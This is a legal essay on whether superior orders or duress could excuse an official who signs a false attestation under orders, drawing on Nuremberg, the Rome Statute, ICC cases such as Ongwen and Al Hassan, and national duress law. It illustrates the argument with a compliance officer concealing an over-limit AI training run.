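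The judges wrote in Military Tribunal II's *Superior Orders* that a soldier is "a reasoning agent" who has to obey only lawful orders. Otherwise a sergeant could order a corporal to shoot the lieutenant, and the corporal would be blameless. One defendant, Willy Seibert, asked for a night to consider whether he would shoot his own parents if ordered to. The next morning he said he would not, and then said he would not shoot an innocent Jewish couple either. The judges concluded that by his own account he had some choice about which orders to obey.

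The Nuernberg Military Tribunals left two ways for an order to help a defendant. He could show that he acted under duress, or that he did not know the order was illegal and had a good excuse for not knowing, as the tribunals' official record sets out. None of these defendants could show excusable ignorance after two decades of Nazi campaigning against Jews.

The judges were less strict about duress than Córdova would be. In *Duress Needed for Plea of Superior Orders*, Military Tribunal II held that no law requires an innocent man to give up his life to avoid committing a crime he condemns. The threat had to be "imminent, real and inevitable". It said no court would punish a man forced to pull a lethal lever with a loaded pistol at his head, but the danger did not always have to be that immediate.

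The excuse also covered only what the defendant did while the threat lasted, and the harm he avoided had to be in some proportion to the harm he did. A subordinate who killed someone he knew to be innocent could not excuse the killing by showing that he would have faced "a few days of confinement" for refusing.

The judges also asked whether the defendant agreed with the order. If he approved of its purpose, he could not claim he was forced, and he had to remain opposed to it after his initial shock. This makes duress harder to plead than it would be under the moral-choice test alone, because a person can be in real danger and still share the superior's aims.

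The evidence of coercion was also weak. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the units, testified that he had excused men who disagreed with the killings and sent some of them home. Another witness described a commander who reassigned people he considered too soft. Werner Braune claimed that asking for release was pointless but admitted that he had never tried, and he had openly defied his superiors in Norway without punishment. Facing History's *Obeying Orders* cites the historian Doris Bergen, who found that the Nazis did not harm Germans who refused to kill.

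Several defendants argued that refusing would have achieved nothing because a successor would have carried out the order. Military Tribunal II replied in *German Precedent on Superior Order Doctrine* that nobody could know what a successor would do, that a series of refusals might have made the order unworkable, and that in any case no execution would have taken place that day. A compliance officer might similarly argue that refusing to sign would have achieved nothing because a colleague was willing to.

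No defendant proved a serious threat, so the court never had to acquit a man who had killed to save himself. Its remark about the loaded pistol is therefore weaker precedent than its rejection of the pleas it heard.

### A civilian ordered to sign

Principle IV covers orders from a government as well as from a superior, so it can apply to a civil servant instructed by a minister as well as to a soldier. When the Commission separated it from Principle III, which denies heads of state and responsible officials any protection based on their position, Hudson and Córdova understood Principle IV to cover officials with less responsibility. Scelle added that under a totalitarian government even a private individual acts on orders from the top. On that view, the principle would also cover a compliance officer at a company.

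But the principle applies only to crimes under international law, so it would normally matter to an official who signs a false certificate only if signing made them an accomplice to such a crime. If the official knew that the certificate hid preparations for a massacre, the ministry's order alone would not excuse signing it. A threat of dismissal almost certainly would not excuse it either, if the threat of a few days in a cell cannot excuse a killing.

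In the ordinary case of a concealed training run, Principle IV does not affect whether the official has a defence. A national court trying the official for false statements could borrow the moral-choice test, but only if its own law gave it the authority.

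## When does the Rome Statute still accept a plea of superior orders?

Principle IV did not settle what should happen to a subordinate who honestly believed that an order was lawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute does, at least for the crimes that the ICC can try. An order from a government or a superior, military or civilian, does not relieve a person of responsibility unless:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey that government or superior;
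- the person did not know that the order was unlawful; and
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The accused must meet all three conditions. Under paragraph 2, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. Paragraph 2 does not mention aggression, but few people senior enough to commit that crime could claim that an order had misled them.

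Article 33 would not govern the trial of an ordinary false attestation, but it is the most detailed modern rule on superior orders, and countries have copied it. Canada's war crimes act of 2000, reproduced in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*, sets the same conditions. A court or treaty drafter looking for a rule to apply to the compliance officer would probably start with Article 33.

### The bargain in Rome

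Governments had tried to write a general rule on superior orders before they took up the question in Rome in 1998. In 1977 a conference on the laws of war considered a text that would have denied the plea to anyone who knew, or should have known, that they were committing a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions. The text won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed (Garraway 1999, *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*). Charles Garraway, a British army lawyer, was in the UK delegation in Rome.

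Supporters of absolute liability argued in Rome that an order to commit an international crime is always unlawful and so can never create a duty to obey. A subordinate with a real excuse could plead duress or mistake instead. The United States led the states that wanted conditional liability. They relied on the old argument from military discipline and said that a soldier who cannot tell whether an order is legal risks punishment whether he obeys or refuses.

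That soldier was harder to disregard in 1998 than in 1945. The Nuremberg Charter's drafters knew whom they were going to try, and the Soviet negotiator Iona Nikitchenko asked whether it made sense to speak of major criminals as carrying out a superior's orders. The negotiators in Rome were writing rules for future wars. They were also still drafting the list of crimes, so they did not know whether the court would try only large-scale atrocities or also single offences by junior soldiers.

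Each side got part of what it wanted, with conditional liability for war crimes and absolute liability for genocide and crimes against humanity. The supporters of absolute liability also got the default reversed. Early drafts made an order a defence unless certain facts ruled it out, as Garraway explained in Articles of War's *Superior Orders and the International Criminal Court* (2024), whereas under the final text an order is no defence unless certain conditions are met. Langmack (2025), in *A (Hopefully) Overlooked Afterthought*, infers from the different treatment of war crimes that the United States was mainly concerned about its own soldiers, and regards the article as a diplomatic compromise with no deeper logic.

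### Did Article 33 depart from customary law?

The compromise's best-known critic, the international lawyer Paola Gaeta, argued in *The defense of obedience of superior orders* (1999) that customary law had already settled on absolute liability and that the negotiators had no good reason to abandon it. She pointed to the Nuremberg Charter and the later tribunals that copied its rule. National courts had often used the softer test of manifest illegality, but many of their cases concerned ordinary military offences. When they applied it to war crimes, they nearly always found the order manifestly illegal, so the accused would have lost under either rule. She also thought that the war crimes listed in the Rome Statute were so blatantly criminal that nobody could need the defence.

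Garraway replied to the last point with the example of bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, the use of which is one of the listed crimes. Few private soldiers could recognise such a bullet, and a soldier who fires issued ammunition in good faith seems a poor candidate for a war crimes prosecution.

He also thought that Gaeta had misread the history. In the early 1940s an Allied subcommittee reported that most countries' laws accepted the plea unless the order was "blatantly illegal". The Charter's drafters dropped that idea because they had only major war criminals in mind, but American judges at Nuremberg soon brought it back when they tried other defendants. In the Hostage Case, they held that a subordinate who did not know an order was illegal, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, lacked the wrongful intent that a crime requires. In the High Command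 Case, judges would not convict generals for using prisoners of war to build fortifications, because the law on that point was unclear.

Those two cases do not refute Gaeta. Under absolute liability, a defendant could still argue that he lacked the intent for the crime, and the judges in the Hostage Case said exactly that. Garraway himself doubts that any case decided under the strict Nuremberg rule would have come out differently under Article 33. If he is right, the old cases cannot show which rule the courts were following. The disagreement is about whether a subordinate's mistaken belief that an order is legal deserves a defence of its own, or matters only when the definition of the crime makes it relevant.

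### A mistake about the law

Under Article 32 of the Statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Mistake of fact or mistake of law*, a person who did not realise that their conduct was a crime normally remains guilty, with two exceptions. First, a mistake of law can excuse them if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. For example, Coco (2025) points out in *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* that the war crime of wilfully denying a prisoner a fair trial requires the accused to know about the legal rights involved. Second, a mistake of law can excuse them "as provided for in article 33".

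That cross-reference is the best evidence for the view that Article 33 is a special rule on mistake of law and does not make obedience an excuse in itself. Antonio Vallini, a criminal lawyer at the University of Pisa, defends a version of this view in *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (2026). He starts from two ways an order can affect a subordinate. It can guide, by persuading the subordinate that the act is right or lawful, or coerce, by pushing the subordinate to act anyway through discipline or fear.

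Ordinary defences already cover some cases in which a soldier follows an unlawful order. If a commander tells a pilot that a village is a missile depot, and the pilot cannot find out the truth, he can plead mistake of fact. If the commander threatens to shoot him, he can plead duress. Vallini thinks neither defence covers a soldier trained to act on a command before considering whether it is lawful. He calls this "instinctive obedience" and argues that it makes a mistake about the law easier to forgive than the same mistake by someone with time to think. On his account, Article 33 is meant for this soldier, which explains why it requires both a legal duty to obey and a mistaken belief that the order was lawful.

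Vallini concludes that Article 33 follows earlier case law. Courts had long excused a few low-ranking soldiers who could not see that an order was criminal, and the Nuremberg rule looked absolute only because the defendants were senior and the crimes atrocious. This account fits the cases well, but Article 33 does not mention instinct or time pressure. A civil servant with a legal duty to obey and a week to consider the order could meet the first condition as easily as an infantryman.

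Vallini also insists that the article can only excuse the subordinate and never justifies the act.

### When is an order manifestly unlawful?

The most famous description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli military court. In October 1956, Israeli border police near Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were coming home from work and did not know that a curfew had started. The court that tried the police held that the illegality of such an order should "fly like a black flag above the order given", and that illegality only a legal expert could detect would not be enough. The District Court of Jerusalem repeated the phrase in 1961 when it convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

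The black flag test applies regardless of what the particular defendant noticed. According to War on the Rocks, when Lieutenant William Calley pleaded superior orders for the killings at My Lai, American judges held that it made no difference whether he was the most ignorant or the most intelligent man in the US Army in Vietnam, because any soldier would have known that killing defenceless civilians was illegal.

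In 2024 the ICC's judges adopted a similar standard, under which the illegality must be "obvious and self-evident to a reasonable person in the circumstances". Vallini reads "the circumstances" as including the accused's role and the knowledge that goes with it. A senior, well-educated person can therefore seldom show that an order was not manifestly unlawful. He also notes that the few successful pleas involved low-ranking people and technical war crimes, which were breaches of detailed rules about how to fight rather than atrocities.

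### Al Hassan

The ICC first dealt with Article 33 in the case of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, a commissioner of the Islamic police in Timbuktu while the armed groups Ansar Dine and al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb held the city in 2012 and early 2013. His lawyer told the judges that he had carried out court orders, as police do around the world (*The Independent's Lawyer says alleged Mali extremist was only obeying orders*). On June 26, 2024, the judges convicted him of crimes including torture. Their discussion of superior orders begins on page 815 of the 822-page judgment (ICC's *Le Procureur c. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud*, 2024).

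The Al Hassan Defence covered mistake, superior orders and duress together in part of one page of its closing brief. In a later brief, it argued that prosecutors had failed to disprove all three (Al Hassan Defence, 2023). Garraway had noted in 1999 that the Statute left it unclear how much an accused must prove under Article 33, since another article protects defendants from having to disprove the charges. The judges did not need to resolve this, because the defence had offered almost nothing to support the plea of superior orders, and they wrote that it "ought to be dismissed on this basis alone".

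They interpreted the article anyway. By considering the plea at all, they implied that an armed group that controls territory can create a "legal obligation to obey", even though no state had authorised its laws. Langmack agrees, because someone who disobeys such a group faces punishment whether or not foreign lawyers recognise its rules.

Langmack objects to the other two points. First, the judges held that Article 33 protects only a person who commits a crime directly, not someone who assists or contributes to it. They reasoned that the article refers to a crime "committed" by a person, and that another part of the Statute uses that verb only for direct perpetrators. Langmack answers that for much of the negotiations the draft referred to a person's "conduct" or to persons who "acted" on orders, and that nobody recorded a reason for the change. The Statute also uses "committed" in its rules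 on arrest warrants. If the word had the same narrow meaning there, the court could not order the arrest of an accomplice.

The result is also unfair. A soldier at a distant command post who is ordered to arrange transport may know much less about the crime than the soldiers who carry it out, yet only the soldiers who carry it out could use the defence. Vallini calls this paradoxical. He suggests the judges may have been thinking of a subordinate who is lawfully ordered to, for example, deliver weapons, and does so in a way that helps someone else commit a crime. That would explain why the order gives no excuse, but the judges did not limit their ruling to such cases.

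Second, the judges held that if the same conduct is both a war crime and a crime against humanity, the order is manifestly unlawful for both. The ruling has some appeal because a subordinate need only recognise that an order is plainly illegal, not which crime it involves. Langmack objects that paragraph 2 was a concession to one group of states, not a finding that every crime against humanity is obvious. Deciding whether a detention breaks "fundamental rules of international law", for example, can require careful legal analysis. The ruling also removes the defence for some war crimes, although several states had insisted that it cover all of them.

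Neither ruling affected the outcome, and both sides dropped their appeals, so the ICC's appeal judges never reviewed the rulings. Later judges could decide differently. If they follow the first ruling, a person charged with assisting a crime cannot use Article 33 at all. That would matter a great deal to a signer, because the most realistic way for a false attestation to reach the ICC is as assistance to someone else's war crime.

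### Does an executive have a legal duty to obey a ministry?

If a national law copied Article 33 and applied it to the compliance officer, the officer would first have to show a legal obligation to obey the ministry.

Most company employees have no such legal obligation to obey. A ministry can regulate a developer, fine it or cancel its contracts, but it does not command the developer's officers as a colonel commands a lieutenant. Garraway argues that neither a moral duty nor the fear of losing one's job is enough. The judges in Al Hassan accepted that a civilian hierarchy could qualify, but only if it resembled a military one.

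The captain of the *Asso 28*, a civilian ship, rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat. He then obeyed a man who said he was a Libyan customs officer, and took them to Libyan waters to hand them over to the coastguard there. Italian courts convicted him, and Vallini uses the case to illustrate why obedience outside a formal chain of command gets no special leniency. According to Chest of Books' *Legal Liability Of Public Officials*, an old US treatise, American courts made a similar distinction in suits by private individuals, giving soldiers some protection for obeying orders but refusing it to civil officials, who had less need to obey at once.

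Some governments do have legal power over companies and their staff. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An officer instructed by an intelligence agency could argue that this creates a legal obligation to obey. The wording of Article 33 helps this argument a little, because it requires a general duty to obey the government's orders, not a duty to carry out the particular order. A requirement of the second kind could rarely be met, since an unlawful order rarely binds anyone. But a duty that falls on every citizen is much looser than the strict subordination that Vallini and the judges describe.

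A signer who works for the state has a stronger plea. A military officer who runs a government laboratory has a duty to obey. A civil servant often has a statutory duty to do so, though Garraway would still ask whether disobedience carries any penalty worse than dismissal.

### Does knowing the statement is false mean knowing the order is unlawful?

The second condition concerns whether the officer actually knew that the order was unlawful. The officer knew that the training run had exceeded the limit, so there was no mistake of fact. But the officer could have known that the statement was false and still believed that the government was entitled to order it. Governments lawfully keep military secrets, and the ministry might have told the officer that a classified exemption covered the run.

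That belief could be sincere, and in some countries it would help the defendant even without Article 33. In 2014 the US Justice Department accepted that a "wilful" false statement under section 1001 requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An American officer who honestly thought the ministry could authorise the statement might therefore lack the state of mind required for the offence. This defence is similar to the first exception in Article 32.

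A belief that the home government's law permits the lie is less useful in a court that applies international law. One of the three judges in Al Hassan, Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua, would have accepted a mistake-of-law defence for the floggings because Al Hassan believed that Sharia law allowed them. Coco criticises this because Mindua did not identify any part of the crimes that required legal knowledge. Coco thinks such a belief might reduce the sentence but does not make the accused innocent.

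The officer's job also makes ignorance hard to believe, because a compliance officer is expected to know what the treaty requires. A court could also infer that the officer knew the order was unlawful if ministry officials refused to put it in writing or told the officer to delete the training logs.

### Is a lie on a compliance form manifestly unlawful?

The argument that an order to falsify a declaration is not manifestly unlawful starts with the black flag test. Judges developed that test for massacres, and a false number on a form does not shock people in the same way. The number is wrong only because of a treaty with technical definitions, so the offence is more like the fortifications in the High Command Case than the killings at My Lai. People also know that states deceive each other, so an employee might reasonably suppose that misleading a rival government about a secret project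 is a normal part of national security, much as an intelligence officer lawfully uses a false name.

A British court in Hamburg heard a plea of this kind in 1946. Gerhard Grumpelt, a German naval officer, had sunk two submarines after Germany agreed to hand them over to the Allies. He said he had received a general order to scuttle submarines and nobody had told him the terms of the surrender. The court did not believe him and convicted him. Vallini thinks the judges would have acquitted him if they had believed him, because sinking one's own submarine is not obviously a crime to someone who does not know what his government has signed.

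An officer who signs a treaty attestation cannot say the same. The form exists because of the treaty, and its text states what the signer is certifying. To see that the order is wrong, the officer needs to know only that one must not knowingly sign a false official certificate. Most adults know this, and every compliance officer does. It takes no expertise in the law of war or in wounding effects. The officer also has time to reread the form and call a lawyer, unlike a soldier under fire.

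The comparison with intelligence work is weak for a related reason. A government has not promised other states that it will never use false identities, but it has promised the other treaty parties accurate attestations, and they rely on them.

The arguments for manifest illegality are stronger when the signer knows that the central claim is false than when the dispute is over how to count the computing power used in several linked runs. In such a dispute, the officer may not have known that the statement was false. The hardest case is a junior official whose ministry produces a plausible legal opinion that a secret exemption applies. A reasonable person in that job might not recognise the order as manifestly illegal. A chief compliance officer who received the same opinion would have more reason to ask why the form could not mention the exemption if it was real.

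## What must someone threatened by their own government prove to plead duress?

A compliance officer who realises that the ministry's secret exemption is a sham can no longer claim that the order looked lawful, but may still be able to plead duress if they signed out of fear.

Duress requires a threat but not an order, so a kidnapper with no authority can put a person under duress. Most people who plead duress admit they knew the act was illegal, and this does not bar the plea. An order may help to prove the threat, particularly in a country where officials who disobey often disappear, but it adds nothing else to the plea. By contrast, a court applying the moral-choice test in Principle IV considers the order and the threat together.

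### The definition in the Rome Statute

The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had no written rule on duress. Lubaale (2025), in *The Defence of Duress*, notes that the Rome Statute was the first founding text of an international criminal court to include one. Under Article 31(1)(d), a person is not criminally responsible if:

- a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to that person or someone else caused the conduct;
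- the person acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat; and
- the person did not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they were trying to avoid.

The threat can come from other people or from circumstances beyond the person's control. It can be against anyone, so a threat to kill the officer's brother would qualify, but it must be a threat of death or bodily harm. A ministry that threatens to dismiss the officer, cancel a licence or bankrupt the company has not put the officer under duress in this sense.

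The last condition concerns intent, so the accused does not have to show that the harm they avoided was actually greater than the harm they caused. Suppose an officer signs a false document, intending to save a brother's life. If the hidden model later injures people, those injuries would not defeat the plea unless the officer had known they were likely.

Lubaale, a criminal lawyer at the University of Greenwich, would delete this condition because duress is normally an excuse, while comparing the two harms belongs to justification. The comparison also partly repeats the requirement to act reasonably. Her objection is strongest when the accused has killed several people to save one. Someone who has signed a false statement can meet the condition much more easily.

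No ICC judges have yet applied the second or third condition to a defendant. In both of the court's duress cases, the judges who rejected the plea did so on the first condition alone, because they found no threat of the required kind.

### Erdemović and the killing of innocent people

The most famous case on duress came before the Yugoslavia tribunal. In July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm. He thought he had killed about 70 of them himself. He said he refused at first, and that his commander then told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims.

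In October 1997 the appeals judges decided by three votes to two that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier charged with a war crime or crime against humanity that involved killing innocent people. Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, found that civil law countries such as France generally allow the defence even for murder, while most common law countries do not. They settled the question on policy grounds, reasoning that the law of war exists to protect human life and that soldiers must know it binds them even at gunpoint.

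Judge Antonio Cassese dissented. He thought that the majority had in effect created a rule and applied it retroactively. In his view the ordinary law of duress applied to killing as it did to everything else. He set out four conditions, which Lubaale summarises:

- the accused faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb;
- the accused had no adequate way of averting it;
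- the crime was not disproportionate to the threatened harm; and
- the accused had not voluntarily brought the situation about.

Cassese accepted that someone who had killed would rarely satisfy the condition on proportion. He thought Erdemović might, because if he had refused, the other soldiers would have shot the prisoners anyway and he would have died too. The judges in the Einsatzgruppen trial had dismissed a similar argument, but none of those defendants had shown that he risked death.

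The Rome Statute's duress defence has no exception for killing, but Lubaale thinks the ICC has not settled whether duress can excuse it. That question does not affect someone who only made a false statement. The majority's bar covered killing, and English law, which is equally strict about murder, allows duress as a defence to perjury. A false attestation also meets Cassese's proportionality condition far more easily than a shooting does, at least if the signer has no reason to expect that anyone will die.

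Duress could be unavailable as a defence if the attestation helped someone commit a massacre. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Howe* in 1987, English law has denied the defence to people who assist a murder as well as to the murderer. An officer who signed an attestation knowing that it would conceal preparations for mass killing might therefore be unable to plead duress in an English court, even if they did nothing else.

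### Ongwen and the timing of the harm

Dominic Ongwen was the first defendant to plead duress at the ICC. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group under Joseph Kony, abducted him when he was about nine. He later commanded one of its four brigades. In 2021 the court convicted him of more than 60 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, including murder, torture and rape. His lawyers argued that Kony killed people who disobeyed, and that Ongwen had lived under this threat ever since his abduction.

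The trial judges found that Dominic Ongwen had faced no threat of death or serious injury when he committed the crimes. The evidence included the fact that he and other commanders had defied Kony, and that Ongwen had once tried to escape and was later promoted (Kenny, 2024, *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen*). The judges also considered his loyalty and the fact that he had committed some of his crimes in private, where Kony could hardly have been forcing him. His lawyers argued that Kony's reputed power to read minds made the danger immediate, but the judges found that fighters usually stopped believing in this power after some years.

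In December 2022 the appeals judges confirmed Ongwen's conviction, rejecting his lawyers' argument that a genuine fear of the consequences was enough. They held that courts must assess a threat objectively, which requires a real threat or at least a situation in which a reasonable person would have expected serious harm. Under this test, an officer who wrongly believes that the ministry will have them killed would have no defence unless a reasonable person in the same position would have feared the same thing.

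The appeals judges also agreed that "imminent" and "continuing" describe the harm, not the threat. Duress is unavailable if the harm would not have happened "sufficiently soon". The ICC's *Summary Judgment of the Appeals Chamber in The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2022) puts this less strictly. It treats timing as one of the criteria for deciding whether a threat existed, and requires the threat to be "present" and real at the time of the crime, whether the harm would follow immediately or later. Suppose the ministry tells the officer in March that if the April attestation is truthful, the officer's brother will die in prison before the summer. The threat is present in March, but the death is months away. The officer could rely on the summary's wording, while a prosecutor would quote "sufficiently soon". The judges did not need to decide how soon the harm must follow, because Ongwen had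 faced no threat at all.

### Al Hassan and a climate of fear

Al Hassan's case at the ICC in 2024 raised the same problem in circumstances closer to life under an authoritarian government. He joined an armed group as an adult, after it captured his city, and said that he and his family would have been in danger if he had not cooperated.

Two of the three judges, Tomoko Akane and Kimberly Prost, followed Ongwen and rejected the plea. They required an imminent threat at the time of the crime and held that an "abstract danger" was not enough, even if it never went away. According to Coco, they found that members who disagreed with the group risked imprisonment or expulsion, but there was no evidence that the group killed them. Al Hassan's lawyers said that he might have had to go into exile or been treated as a traitor by the group, but the judges considered both too hypothetical. They gave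 no weight to the money and logistics he would have needed to leave. He also could not rely on a danger he had accepted by joining voluntarily, knowing the group's goals for Timbuktu.

Under the ruling on imprisonment, a threat of prison is not enough by itself to establish duress. The official would have to show that prison meant torture or a serious risk of dying there. This makes the defence harder to use, because governments that want a signature will often threaten prison before they threaten death.

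The third judge, Mindua, would have acquitted Al Hassan on all charges because of duress. He thought that the appeals judges in Ongwen had read the Statute so narrowly that duress risked losing all meaning as a defence. In his view, an imminent threat could be a general state of emergency that persisted over time, even if the threat would not be carried out at once. It had to exist objectively, but judges should also consider how the accused perceived it. He found that Al Hassan and his family had lived under a threat that could have become reality at any moment.

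If other judges adopted this view, officials in many dictatorships could plead duress without pointing to any particular threat. A ministry would not have to threaten an officer explicitly, because everyone would know what happened to people who refused. Coercion often works this way in such places, so Mindua's account is somewhat realistic.

He applies it much less convincingly to Al Hassan. According to Opinio Juris' *Al Hassan* (2024), he found duress in the pressure to join the jihadists when they took power, but identified no threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm and did not discuss whether Al Hassan had intended the lesser harm. Coco and Lubaale both object that he cited no concrete evidence of what would have happened to Al Hassan if he had left. Prost wrote that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that anyone in the group had been compelled to commit these acts.

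Mindua's opinion still contributed to acquittals on several counts, including rape and sexual slavery, because Akane also voted to acquit on them. She thought prosecutors had failed to prove parts of those charges. The appeals were dropped, so no higher court reviewed Mindua's reasoning either.

Every panel has followed the strict rule and only Mindua has departed from it, so Lubaale somewhat overstates the problem when she calls the court's rulings on duress inconsistent. Her criticism of the rule itself is stronger. Courts require the threatened harm to be imminent because a person with time can go to the police. Lubaale argues that people who cannot get help from the police, however much time they have, should not lose the defence just because the harm is a few weeks away. The requirement to act reasonably would still exclude those who had a safe alternative. She does not discuss threats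 from a government, but her argument applies particularly well to them because the police may work for whoever made the threat.

As a compromise, she also proposes that courts assess the threat by asking what a reasonable person with the accused's history and in the accused's position would have believed. Under that test, an officer could cite the disappearance of a colleague who had refused to sign, but could not rely on having an unusually nervous temperament.

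### Which threats count in national courts

A national court would be more likely than the ICC to try someone for a false attestation, and it would use its own definition of duress. A threat of dismissal or of losing a licence would almost certainly not amount to duress in the United States, England, Germany or France. These countries differ more on whether a threat of detention would be enough.

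US federal courts require a threat of death or serious bodily injury. Many states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962. The Code excuses a person who gave in to unlawful force, or a threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. It covers only force against people, not threats against property or reputation. A threat of ordinary prosecution fails because a lawful arrest is not unlawful force. A threat of secret detention is more arguable, because the Code's chapter on self-defence defines unlawful force to include wrongful confinement, and a defendant could ask a state court to read the duress section in the same way.

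English courts require a threat of death or serious injury to the accused or to someone close to them, such as a partner or child. The threat does not have to be the only reason for the crime. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a drug smuggler had faced death threats, heavy debts and possible exposure of his homosexuality. The Court of Appeal held that only the death threats could support duress, but he could rely on them even if the other pressures also influenced him. An officer who feared both for a brother's life and for their own job could make the same argument.

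English law is less clear about imprisonment. In *R v Steane* (1947), the Lord Chief Justice described duress as fear of violence or imprisonment. But in *R v Dao* (2012) the Court of Appeal took the provisional view that a threat of false imprisonment was not enough without a threat of death or serious injury.

Steane, a British actor living in Germany when the war began, read the news on German radio after the Gestapo had beaten him and threatened to send his wife and children to a concentration camp. A jury convicted him of acts likely to assist the enemy, done with intent to assist it. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the jury might have decided that he intended only to save his family. It did not rely on duress. This reasoning helps a defendant when the offence requires a particular purpose, as New York's felony of filing a false document with intent to defraud the state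 does. It helps little when prosecutors need to prove only that the signer knew the statement was false.

Germany has the most generous rule on detention. Section 35 of its Criminal Code excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to their own life, limb or freedom, or to that of a relative or someone else close to them. "Freedom" here means physical liberty, so a threat of unlawful imprisonment can qualify, but a person must normally put up with a lawful arrest and trial. Losing a job does not endanger life, limb or freedom. The officer could try Section 34, which also protects property and other interests, but it applies only if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed, and a salary is unlikely to outweigh compliance with an arms control treaty.

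Article 122-2 of the French Penal Code covers anyone who acted under "a force or constraint" that they could not resist. The Code does not list which harms count, so a threat of detention could qualify in principle. In practice, most pleas fail on the requirement that the accused could not resist. Lubaale reports that the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, asks what an ordinary person would have done and disregards the accused's individual circumstances. A threat of dismissal is therefore unlikely to qualify, because an ordinary person can refuse to commit a crime and look for another job.

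### The chance to escape or report the threat

A defendant who faced a sufficiently serious threat can still lose the defence by failing to take a safe opportunity to escape it. The best-known English example is a perjury case. Linda Hudson and Elsie Taylor, two teenage witnesses, lied at a trial for wounding because a gang had threatened to injure them, and one of its members was watching from the gallery. Prosecutors argued that they could have asked for police protection. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions in 1971, holding that the threat was just as compelling if the gang could carry it out on the streets that night, even though it could not do so in the courtroom.

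In *R v Hasan* (2005) the House of Lords took a much stricter view. Lord Bingham said that if the accused did not expect the harm to follow "immediately or almost immediately", there was little room for doubt that they could have gone to the police or avoided it in some other way. He did not accept that a witness in a courtroom had no chance to escape a threat that nobody could carry out there. A signer alone in an office, with several days before the deadline, would struggle to distinguish their case from the witness's.

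But Lord Bingham had criminal gangs in mind and assumed that the police would help. US courts have considered cases in which the police might not. Under *United States v. Bailey* (1980), duress fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative to committing the crime. In 1984 a federal appeals court applied that idea to Juan Contento-Pachon, a Bogotá taxi driver who had swallowed balloons of cocaine and flown to Los Angeles after a trafficker threatened to kill his wife and child. He said he had not gone to the Colombian police because he believed traffickers paid them. The court held that a jury should decide whether he had a reasonable chance to escape, since escaping would have meant giving up his job and moving his family out of the traffickers' reach.

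In *R v Ruzic* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional the Criminal Code's rule that duress required a threat of immediate harm from someone who was present. A man in Belgrade had threatened to harm Marijana Ruzic's mother unless Ruzic carried heroin to Toronto, and Ruzic did not trust the Belgrade police to protect her. Lubaale explains that Canadian courts instead ask whether the accused had a safe avenue of escape, whether the threat was close enough in time to the crime, and whether the harm caused was proportionate to the harm threatened.

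German law requires that the accused had no other way to avert the danger. Its courts treat a long-lasting danger as present if it could turn into harm at any moment, which resembles Mindua's reading of the Rome Statute. French law requires that the accused could not resist, which leads to a similar result to the other countries' rules, since a person who could have safely reported the threat was able to resist it.

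A compliance officer who pleads duress might have to explain why they did not leave the country, ask a court for help or tell the treaty's inspectors. The strength of that explanation would depend on facts such as whether the government had taken the officer's passport, or whether a threatened relative could leave too. Opportunities that arise after the officer signs a false declaration also matter. If inspectors interview the officer privately a month later and offer protection, staying silent is much harder to excuse than signing was.

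Courts also deny the defence to people who are to blame for the danger. English law excludes an accused who voluntarily associated with criminals and should have foreseen the risk of violent pressure, even if they did not foresee the crime they would be forced to commit. German and French law have comparable limits. Merely taking a job at an AI developer would not bar the defence. An officer who had willingly falsified earlier attestations for a bonus, and was threatened when they tried to stop, would have a much weaker claim to it.

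### Who has to prove it

In England the accused only has to point to some evidence of duress, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. German judges investigate the facts themselves and give the accused the benefit of any remaining doubt about whether the danger existed. French courts generally expect the person who pleads constraint to prove it.

Under US federal law, the accused must prove duress. The leading case, *Dixon v. United States* (2006), involved false statements. Keshia Dixon bought guns at two Texas gun shows in 2003, giving a false address and falsely stating that she was not under indictment. She said that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. She argued that prosecutors should have to disprove duress because the offences required her to act knowingly or wilfully. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a person who lies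 under threat still knows that the statement is false, and held that she had to prove that duress was more likely than not. The same reasoning would apply to a frightened executive who certified a false compute figure. States make their own rules, and New York also puts the burden on the defendant.

In Ongwen, the ICC's appeals judges held that an accused person who pleads duress must present evidence to support the plea. Prosecutors do not have to disprove each element of duress, but they must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

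These differences could decide a case, because a government that threatens an officer into signing will probably avoid leaving a record. When the only evidence is the officer's account of a private conversation, an English jury must acquit if it thinks the account might be true, while an American jury must convict unless it finds the account more likely true than not. In any country, an officer would have a stronger defence if they had told a lawyer or relative about the threat when it happened.

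### What a failed plea can still earn

A person who cannot prove duress may still receive a lighter sentence. The Yugoslavia tribunal's rule on mitigation, copied from the Nuremberg Charter, covered only orders, but the judges also considered threats when sentencing.

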